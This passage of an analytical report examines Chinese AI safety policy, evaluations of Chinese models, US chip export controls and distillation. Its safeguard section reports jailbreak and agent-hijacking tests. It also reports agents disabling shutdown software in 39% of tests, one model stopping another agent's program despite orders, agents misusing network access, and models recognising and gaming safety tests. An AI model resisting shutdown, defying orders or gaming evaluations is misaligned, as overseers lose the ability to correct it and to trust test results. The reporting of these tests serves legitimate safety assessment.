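Chinese policy documents address those dangers. In September 2024, the CAC oversaw an AI Safety Governance Framework that did not rule out a future AI obtaining resources by itself, copying itself and competing with humans for control. Version 2.0, from September 2025, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle, according to NDTV's *Explained*. In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents that call for developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper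 behaviour and for users to keep the final decision.

A third version of the framework, published on 14 September 2026, warned that AI was tending towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, and that the technology might escape human control. That is close to Amodei's argument for slowing down. Yet on the same day the state-owned China Daily called the American proposals for a slowdown "self-serving", as The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* reported. Amodei had also asked for tighter curbs on Chinese developers, so Beijing had reasons to object even if it took the danger seriously.

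None of the three frameworks creates a binding duty that grows with a model's capability. The state's testing projects also tend to address more ordinary problems. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes an official benchmark, begun that summer, for problems such as data leaks and made-up answers.

Chinese officials believe they can pursue both growth and safety. The 2023 measures commit the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) traces this phrase to a formula Xi Jinping used in 2014. In a July 2026 speech, Xi called for more open-source AI and for AI to stay under control. Webster thinks Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance the two goals.

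### How well do the safeguards hold?

In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's refusals. The American models complied with 8%. CAISI also simulated agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while doing a task for a user. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than American ones to follow the hidden instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords in the simulation.

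Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates", and CAISI's instructions from the White House include looking for weaknesses in Chinese models. Both are reasons to want results from other testers. But a gap as wide as 94% to 8% is hard to explain by the choice of questions.

By July 2026 the evidence was less one-sided. CAISI tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on 30 malicious hacking requests, first as written and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best. The model refused most of them both times. It also resisted all 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried, which could arrive by email, calendar entry or document. When CAISI used software to search for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 lasted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones.

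With samples this small, even a model that refused all 30 requests could, at the usual 95% confidence level, comply with nearly 10% of similar ones. The results also can't be compared directly with DeepSeek's from 2025, because the developer and the tests were different. They do show that a Chinese company can release an open-weight model with fairly robust refusals.

GLM-5.2 did worse when a request had no openly malicious purpose. It never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working attack from a known software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often and in more detail than the American models, although less often than other Chinese models. CAISI didn't check whether the biology answers were correct, so the test measures the model's willingness to help but not how useful its answers would be to someone making a weapon.

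Defenders build attacks to find out which flaws matter, so a request for help building one can be legitimate. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion because it had found more tightly restricted American models less useful. A model that refuses all such requests hinders defenders as well as attackers. The same argument doesn't apply to the biology results, because far fewer people have a good reason to ask for that kind of help.

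The safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 also didn't stop it from developing exploits or attacking a simulated company network when CAISI and UK AISI asked it to. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A human expert would need about 20 hours to do the same. The testers had switched off the American models' filters, so this test doesn't show whether the commercial versions of those models would have refused.

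In its safeguard tests on GLM-5.2, CAISI left the American companies' filters on and ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights with no filters added. This comparison is useful for assessing the risk from an attacker who downloads a model, though the real risk is higher than the scores suggest because the attacker can also train the refusals away. It doesn't show how careful Zhipu is with its own customers, because CAISI never tested the service that Zhipu runs. Part of the measured gap comes from open release, which would leave an American developer's model with fewer safeguards too.

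Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing with staff from Tsinghua University, tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October 2026 through the company's public service. It ran 34 evaluations of whether agents using the model would exceed their instructions, evade oversight or manipulate people. Agents warned that they were about to be shut down disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but this fell to 2% when they were explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. In another task, the model stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite orders not to interfere, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*.

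The drop from 39% to 2% suggests the model mostly prioritizes finishing the job unless it is told otherwise. That is easier to fix than a model that ignores the instruction, but it means safety depends on the operator remembering to give it. Fangcun found V4.1 Flash safer than earlier V4 models and close to or level with leading closed models in several areas, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. Fangcun took no money from DeepSeek, though it has a commercial interest in greater demand for independent tests.

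These behavioural results may make the model look safer than it is, because it often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models went within a few months from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American ones. A low rate of bad behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, whichever country the model comes from.

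This evidence does not explain why Chinese safeguards are weaker. One possible reason is that a company racing to catch up with fewer chips has less to spare for safety work. But a law that rewards political caution would also weaken safeguards, and so would a business built on giving models away. Some Chinese models may also have weaker safeguards because they were distilled from other models, since distillation copies a model's abilities more reliably than its refusals.

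### What Chinese companies publish

Until autumn 2026, most Chinese developers published almost nothing about the safety of particular models. SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading companies released from 2021 to 15 September 2026. It found published test results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine of those 31 had results published at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

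The 3.6% figure probably makes the companies look worse than they are. Nine companies can't have released 95 important models each, so the total must include many minor versions that an American company might not report on either. SemiAnalysis gave no American figure for comparison, and companies may have run tests without publishing them. More tellingly, SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had published tests of a frontier text model that covered hacking, biology and loss of control together, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports on some of their major models.

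Chinese companies could already draw on a voluntary framework for frontier risks, which Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, published in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines", which a model must not cross. Concordia AI and Zhipu are now preparing a scheme for open-weight releases, according to Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin, two policy researchers writing in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. Developers could release a model rated green in full. They would release one rated yellow in stages, with access for vetted researchers, and hold one rated red for review.

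Several Chinese companies changed their safety practices in the autumn. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside evaluations of frontier risks. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes it as the first from a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek paid a third party to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro before release, and Alibaba did not release the weights of its latest flagship model.

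Removing an ability may protect people better than training a model to refuse, because someone who downloads the weights has to teach the model that ability again. The added protection depends on how thoroughly the developers removed the ability, and no published outside tests measure that for either model. Alibaba's decision could also have been commercial, since a company that keeps its weights can charge for every use.

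The new openness has limits. Zhipu took down its public list of software flaws found by GLM-5.3 and now says it will publish such findings through state databases. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reviewed Chinese laboratories' technical papers and found accounts of agents misusing their network access and sometimes crashing internal systems. None of the papers describes an agent breaking out of a secure test environment or harming an outside organisation, though OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted to incidents of that kind. Outsiders can't tell whether Chinese companies have had no such incidents or have reported them only to the authorities.

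### Would Beijing hold a model back?

Chinese officials have been discussing limits on releases since at least July 2026, when they talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign access to China's best models and toughening penalties for stealing AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Lee and Hedlin write that the government later sent people from the CAC and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), its economic planning agency, to AI laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models.

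On 16 October the Commerce Ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. They would ban the export of tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. For other advanced models, The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels* lists three alternative tests: training that took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a size of at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns), or a global top-ten place in certain rankings. Kimi K3 is large enough to meet the size test. A source told Reuters that Beijing was likely to adopt the rules by the end of the year. Companies already have to register some transfers.

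The ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Other evidence suggests that competition is a motive. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that China has recently used the same list of controlled technologies mainly for industries in which it dominates world production, such as rare earths. The general controls are also poorly suited to safety. Foreigners could keep using the models through websites and cloud services, and the rules wouldn't cover open-source technology that is already public. Exporters of other open-source AI could get automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. A dangerous model could therefore still reach the public if the licensing is lenient. The rules would also require permission for large models even if they are harmless.

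The export ban on attack tools is different because it depends on what a model can do. It also seems to have influenced developers before taking force. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that developers released models with weaker offensive abilities after the proposal came out. So rivalry can strengthen a guardrail when a government sees a dangerous capability as an asset worth keeping at home. But the protection is partial, because an export ban doesn't stop Chinese agencies from using the same capability.

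Beijing may find it hard to judge which models to hold back. Lee and Hedlin note that responsibility is spread over several ministries, some of which lack the necessary technical skill, and that many of the best experts work at private institutes that can't demand access to a model. China has no central counterpart to CAISI or UK AISI. But Beijing has more power over Chinese companies than Washington has over American ones. It also has a strong interest in using that power, because it fears losing control of information and so has little reason to tolerate AI it can't control. Officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI, which could finally create duties that depend on a model's capabilities.

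### The Chinese military

The 2023 measures don't restrain the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which can use models that are never offered to the public. Outsiders know about its use of AI mostly from purchasing records. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 2,857 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024 for its report *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025). State defence companies and institutes were the biggest winners, but many private firms and civilian universities also won contracts. In October 2025 Reuters reported that a dozen PLA tenders that year had mentioned DeepSeek. It also described a military vehicle from the state-owned manufacturer Norinco that used DeepSeek and could carry out support tasks by itself.

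Tenders show what a unit wants to buy, which may be more than it can yet use, and the records omit secret contracts. But they suggest a difference from the American dispute over Claude. The PLA can download DeepSeek's weights and run them on its own computers, so DeepSeek has no practical way to prevent a particular use, even if it wanted to. Chinese military researchers did the same with Meta's Llama, an American model, when they built ChatBIT.

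China has published no counterpart to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. In United Nations talks in 2018, it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that the ban would cover very little. To qualify, a weapon would have to be, among other things, impossible to stop once started and able to learn beyond what humans expected. A drone that picks its own targets but has an off switch would fall outside that definition.

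More recent statements are no more specific. In 2026 Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative to the United Nations, urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid an arms race. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders had agreed that AI should "not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese summary has only one line on AI. As Thorbecke quotes it, the line says the two countries should coordinate more, prevent AI's security risks and keep it "always under human control". It does not mention military action.

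## Do export controls buy time for safety or intensify the race?

American export controls on AI chips have probably slowed Chinese developers, but US companies and officials have used little of the time gained to work on safety. The controls also had a large gap, because until November 2026 Chinese companies that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in Malaysia or Indonesia. The US government has now restricted rentals too. That could lengthen the American lead in 2027, but it also gives Chinese developers another reason to switch to Huawei's chips.

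### How the controls work

BIS decides which chips need a licence mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16 = 15,840. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are half as long, so its TPP is the same.

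The first controls, in October 2022, required a licence to send China chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded by making versions for China that exchanged data more slowly. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the data-speed condition, so those versions needed a licence too. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose total processing performance is about 15% of the H100's.

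Since late 2023 the controls have also applied to Chinese companies abroad, so an exporter needs a licence to supply the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company. BIS confirmed the requirement in May 2026, after companies asked whether it still applied, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS clarifies that license requirements for advanced computing items*.

They had reason to ask, because BIS had stopped enforcing a later and much broader rule. The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, days before leaving office. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that the rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with a top tier of 18 countries and limits on how many chips some other countries could receive. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration told BIS officials not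 to enforce it. BIS did not formally repeal it until November 2026.

### Trump's reversals on the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20 as well. Nvidia had no other buyers for the chip and wrote down $4.5 billion of inventory, according to Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025). In July the administration let sales resume. Lutnick said this was because the H20 was no longer Nvidia's fastest product, and officials also hoped to keep China reliant on American chips, as Sims reports in *Trump briefly considered breaking up Nvidia to spur competition, then backed off*.

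In August, Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from high-end chip sales to China. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, complained that the deal gave Washington an incentive to approve sales that would strengthen Chinese AI, according to Semafor's *Republican China hawk dings Trump on chips* (2025).

Trump went further on 8 December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and nearly seven times that of the H20. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal for such licences with case-by-case review. Among the conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, sales of a chip to China couldn't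 exceed half of its sales to American customers, and the chips had to pass through the United States, where they would be tested and the government would charge a 25% tariff.

Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports, citing figures from a House committee, that the Commerce Department approved 879,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips for Chinese companies from December 2025 to May 2026. The companies had asked for 3.4 million. By Epoch AI's middle estimate, smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. The department therefore approved more computing power in six months than smugglers had probably delivered in several years.

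Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the committee in July 2026 that shipments of the approved chips had begun but were very few. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and in November it said it had stopped shipping them. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reported that the company gave no reason.

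Much of the obstruction came from Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters report that Financial Express cites.

### The November 2026 rule on renting chips

A company in Beijing can train a model on chips in a Malaysian data centre without the chips ever entering China. BIS used to say that its rules didn't cover computing power sold as a service, but a new rule restricts remote access to advanced AI chips. BIS dated its announcement of the rule 15 November 2026, although most reports give the 16th, and the rule took effect on the 19th. Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, an unusual arrangement that WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether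 to issue it.

An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre will give companies headquartered in certain countries access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. Those countries are China, including Macau, and others under an American arms embargo, such as Russia, Iran and North Korea. Dividing the threshold by the TPP of one H100 gives

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 chips,

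which fits the figure of about 750 that Reuters published. For Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips the number is lower, since each has a higher TPP.

This is far too little for frontier training. Running at 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would take almost 11 years to do the 10<sup>26</sup> operations of the largest training runs of 2025. A Chinese company can still rent enough for small experiments or to serve a modest number of customers. It could try renting 700 chips at each of several sites, but chips training one large model have to exchange data constantly, and BIS adds up capacity across data centres that share work.

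A data centre that already has the chips needs a licence if it later starts renting more than the threshold to a Chinese company. Suppliers must obtain information about how a data centre checks its customers, and if the data centre won't provide enough, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule also covers customers outside China who train or provide models for Chinese companies.

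The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS thinks smugglers are more likely to divert chips from there. American companies are exempt if their suppliers report each month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the United Arab Emirates as well, with an exception for approved buyers. These examples show how the parts fit together:

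| Case | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A data centre in Japan buys H100s and rents 1,000 of them to Moonshot | Yes |
| An American company's data centre in Japan does the same | Yes |
| A European start-up rents 1,000 new H100s in Japan to train a model for Alibaba | Yes |
| A data centre in Japan buys H100s and rents 500 of them to Moonshot, its only Chinese customer | No |
| A Malaysian company buys H100s for Malaysian customers | Yes |
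| An American company buys H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia, with no Chinese customers | No, but its supplier must report monthly |

The rule exempts computing power used only to recommend products or content, as online shops and social networks do. The exemption doesn't cover systems that generate text, images or software. It is also uncertain because, as Katten points out, under the rule's introduction operators serving recommendation systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence.

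Data centres that were already renting above the threshold also have 90 days. According to VOA, BIS said in guidance on 1 December that some of these operators must have permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. BIS will consider each case separately, so the rule's effect depends heavily on how many licences the agency grants.

A court could also narrow the rule. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of it. BIS had supported a bill to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked this power, but the bill has passed only the House. Foreign governments might also be reluctant to help, although BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

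### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Epoch AI's highest estimate of chip smuggling is more than five times its lowest, because sellers hide the trade, making it hard to measure. Prosecutions show that smuggling happens, but not how much. The Justice and Commerce departments say they have charged 17 people in six investigations under Trump, over chips worth billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*.

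The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that began as an offshore unit of a Chinese gaming firm. Shilov reports in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* that it spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors. At around $30,000 each, that would be about 67,000 chips, a tenth of Epoch AI's middle estimate for all smuggled chips. But Megaspeed also rented out chips in Malaysia, so we can't infer from its purchases how many, if any, went to China.

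The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. The department did not put the company on its Entity List until 23 November 2026, so suppliers need a licence to send it American technology. Megaspeed says it complies with the export rules, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

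The new rule on rentals followed a scandal connected to the same company. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after press reports about his relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* cites a CNN report that investigators hadn't concluded whether she was a Chinese spy. China denies that she was. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. ITPro's *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as CEO* reports that the board said it had consulted senior US officials and was confident his return posed no national security risk.

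BIS announced the rule within days of the resignation. Lawyers had long expected it, so the scandal probably affected its timing more than its content. I can find no similar link between the rule and a new worry about AI safety.

One study found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Even if they did, the patterns can't show whether the developers used smuggled chips or rented chips abroad.

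### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

DeepSeek called its lack of advanced American chips the "single biggest impediment" to competing with American companies, according to a group of senators quoted in Lokmat Times' *Trump's chip export move to China sparks bipartisan outcry* (2025). This fits the figures on computing power, though a company that is behind may like to blame a shortage. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China".

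On 26 November Reuters reported, in a story carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, that Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month but was behind schedule, and that the new limits could push the release into 2027. Reuters also reported that Moonshot trains its models on rented chips, mostly abroad. If it lost all its foreign computing power, Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more, which could delay Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027.

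All of this comes from unnamed sources, and companies that want looser rules or more state support would gain from exaggerating the damage. Zhipu had also fallen behind before the rule could have had much effect. One source partly blamed American companies' defences against distillation, a technique Chinese developers have used to make up for scarce chips. The forecast for Moonshot assumes a complete cut-off, but the company is already looking in Europe, where data centres may still rent it chips up to the threshold or apply for a licence.

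Suppose a complete cut-off slowed major Kimi releases from one every six months to one a year, and that each release matched an American model that was seven months old. With a release every six months, Moonshot is between seven and 13 months behind, or 10 on average. With one a year, it would be between seven and 19 months behind, or 13 on average, so the cut-off would add three months to its average lag. The effect on China as a whole would be smaller if DeepSeek or Zhipu released strong models in between, and larger if less computing power also made each new Kimi model worse.

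The rule may help American developers too. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies forecast the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, but that Nvidia said it had enough waiting customers to avoid any loss. If Jefferies is right about the lost sales and Nvidia is right about the waiting customers, many chips that would have served Chinese developers will go to their competitors instead.

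### Can Huawei fill the gap?

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, less than a quarter of the number Washington later approved for sale to China in six months. Output has probably grown since, but Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing power for training. He expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Huawei's systems can sustain a long training run without failures.

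Part of Huawei's progress may have depended on foreign suppliers. In a December 2025 letter arguing against H200 sales, Moolenaar claimed that Huawei's gains came from a chip obtained illegally through shell companies, and that its next chip would be worse because the company would have to rely on Chinese factories (The Straits Times, *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*).

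Zhipu and DeepSeek have been adapting their models to Huawei's chips, while Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on Nvidia chips abroad. The November rule therefore does the most harm to the companies that had done the least to switch. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks the companies that have already adapted will have a head start, and that China's industry could become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time.

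### Would looser controls keep China dependent?

Nvidia and AMD argue that tight controls speed up China's efforts to build its own chip industry, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) reports. Nvidia has a financial interest in this argument. Customers headquartered in China provided $7.9 billion, about 8% of its revenue, in the quarter to 26 July 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026).

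The H200 reversal partly tested whether American sales would keep China dependent on American chips, which would require Beijing to let the chips in. Beijing kept most of them out, and officials considered making companies buy domestic chips before they could import American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Beijing evidently wants a domestic supply whether or not the United States allows sales.

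Nvidia could answer that Beijing had learned from three years of sudden bans not to rely on American suppliers. The April 2025 restrictions on the H20 came without a grace period for existing orders. On that view, the controls made China determined to replace American chips, and lifting them later couldn't undo that. This is plausible, but it is an argument against imposing the controls in 2022, and it gives Washington little reason to expect that selling more chips now would slow Huawei.

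A stronger objection to the rental rule is that, by pushing training into China, the United States may lose oversight it could later want for checking an agreement to limit very large training runs. When a Chinese company trains a model on American chips in Malaysia, the data center's operator can see how much computing power it uses, and Washington can threaten to cut off the supply. Washington has neither that source of information nor that leverage if the company trains on Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia.

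Washington could have used that tool for safety. It could, for instance, let a Chinese developer rent 5,000 chips if the developer tested whether its models could help with weapons and shared the results. BIS reviews each application separately, so it could try this. But the published conditions for the H200 cover American supply, buyers, taxes and the chips themselves, not how anyone tests the models trained on them.

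### Do the controls make talks harder?

China's Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures after the November rule. The rule didn't stop Trump and Xi from discussing AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day it took effect, but one meeting isn't enough to tell what the two sides might have agreed to without it.

Relations with China also affect how the controls are enforced. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed acting against Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Before November 2026, the Commerce Department hadn't added anyone to the Entity List since October 2025, and it had held off listing DeepSeek. An administration that relaxes enforcement to preserve good relations shortens its lead without requiring any safety commitments from the companies it spares.

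### Controls on models

Governments can restrict models as well as chips. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of some advanced models, but BIS never enforced that part either, and the November rule removed it. The United States therefore now controls chips much more strictly than the models trained on them.

Another option is to cut off foreign users, who briefly lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. A suspension can take effect much faster than chip controls, which take months to slow a rival's training. But it doesn't restrict open-weight models, and if it covers everyone abroad, it also shuts out allies and the foreign researchers who test models for dangers.

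### Has anyone spent the lead on caution?

The case that export controls improve safety depends on the controls lengthening the American lead and on someone using that lead to be more careful. There is reasonable evidence that the controls lengthen the lead, though it has stayed near seven months and might have been almost as long without them.

The second step has hardly happened. OpenAI's short pauses in 2026 followed security failures that it would have had to deal with even if China had been equally advanced. The government's one-month review of new models is voluntary. Anthropic has promised to delay when it is ahead, but it must also be ahead of its American rivals, and chip controls on China don't give it that lead.

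Politicians who support the controls rarely promise to use the time for safety. When six senators proposed in December 2025 to block sales of more powerful chips for 30 months, the Democrat Chris Coons said the bill would ensure that American companies built the next generation of models at home. His argument was for extending the lead, and it gave no reason to slow down. The Trump administration had meanwhile approved H200 sales that could have shortened the lead, in return for a 25% charge. It was therefore more willing to give up some of the lead for money than to use it for testing.

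Amodei is an exception, since he asked for both tighter curbs on China and a slower pace at home. Under his proposal, the time gained from the curbs could allow for the slowdown. If the rental rule did add three months to the lead, for example, Congress could make the one-month review compulsory and American companies would still be further ahead than before.

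## What has been taken from American AI companies, and do safeguards survive the copying?

Anthropic says operators linked to Chinese AI companies collected well over 100 million answers from Claude in 2026, most of them through fake accounts. Training a model on another model's answers is called distillation. It has become the main American complaint about AI theft, though it isn't clearly theft under the law. Anthropic also warns that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Experiments on smaller models suggest this is often true, but a developer who wants to keep the original's refusals can do so.

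### The engineer who copied Google's designs

The best-known court case involves copied files rather than distillation. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets to a personal cloud account between 2022 and 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He was also discussing a senior job at a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors said he had an intern use his Google badge to make it seem he was at the office while he was in China.

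In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison for the thefts (NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives the normal range as zero to six months). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

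The case is therefore much weaker evidence of a Chinese state operation than it seemed in January. It also has little direct bearing on guardrails. Ding took designs for chips, networking equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The Justice Department's list includes no model weights, so there was no copied model that could have lost its refusals or filters. These designs could still help a Chinese company build better data centres, which would narrow the American lead.

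### Has anyone stolen the weights?

A thief who copied a model's weights would get the whole model. RAND's 2024 report on securing weights defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should stop:

1. amateurs
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets
3. criminal syndicates and insiders
4. the routine operations of leading state hackers
5. the top-priority operations of the most capable states

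An employee in Ding's position is a level 3 threat, and level 5 is the protection that RAND judged not yet possible.

None of the 2026 American accusations described below involves stolen weights. That is only mildly reassuring, because a company may not notice a theft or may not disclose it. But the distillation is some evidence that the accused companies don't have Claude's weights. If they did, they could run Claude on their own chips and wouldn't need thousands of fake accounts.

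### How distillation works

The developer of the weaker model, called the student, sends questions to a stronger one, the teacher, and saves the answers. After throwing out the bad ones, it trains the student to give similar answers. For a question x and a teacher's answer y, training tries to reduce

L = −log p(y | x),

where p is the probability that the student would give that answer. The less likely the student was to answer as the teacher did, the larger L is and the more the training changes the student's weights.

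The owner of a teacher model can distill it better than an outsider can. A model produces text one piece at a time, choosing each piece from a list of options with different probabilities. Asked for the capital of Australia, it might give "Canberra" a 90% probability and "Sydney" 6%. The owner can train the student model to match the whole list, while outsiders who buy access to a closed model usually see only the word "Canberra". *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as the usual situation for anyone distilling a model such as GPT-5.

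Besides answers, copiers can use a model's grades, practice tasks and written-out reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade work against a scoring guide to provide grades for reinforcement learning. Other operators wanted tens of thousands of new tasks for their models to practise on. Written-out reasoning is especially valuable because a model trained on it can learn the method as well as the result. American companies restrict access to their models' reasoning, so DeepSeek gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write down the steps that might have led to them.

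A useful distillation dataset can be small. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes the project and adds that distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do. The model being trained must also already be capable, so its developer has to pay for pre-training or start from someone else's open weights.

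Anthropic argues that distillation on a large scale requires advanced chips, and that chip controls therefore limit it. A rough calculation suggests that this is wrong for the simplest kind. Suppose that 16 million exchanges, the total Anthropic reported in February, averaged 1,000 tokens each (a token is a short piece of text, often a word). Training takes about six operations per token for every parameter in use, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion parameters at a time. Training on all the exchanges once would take

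6 × 32 billion × 16 billion ≈ 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations,

or about one 30,000th of the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that the largest training runs probably passed in 2025. The 750 or so H100s that a Chinese company can still rent under the November rule would finish in about three hours. Anthropic's argument is better for reinforcement learning, where the student may have to attempt each task many times.

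### What Anthropic says it found

Anthropic published its first detailed figures in February 2026 and much larger ones in September. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) summarises the September report.

| Company | Report | Exchanges with Claude |
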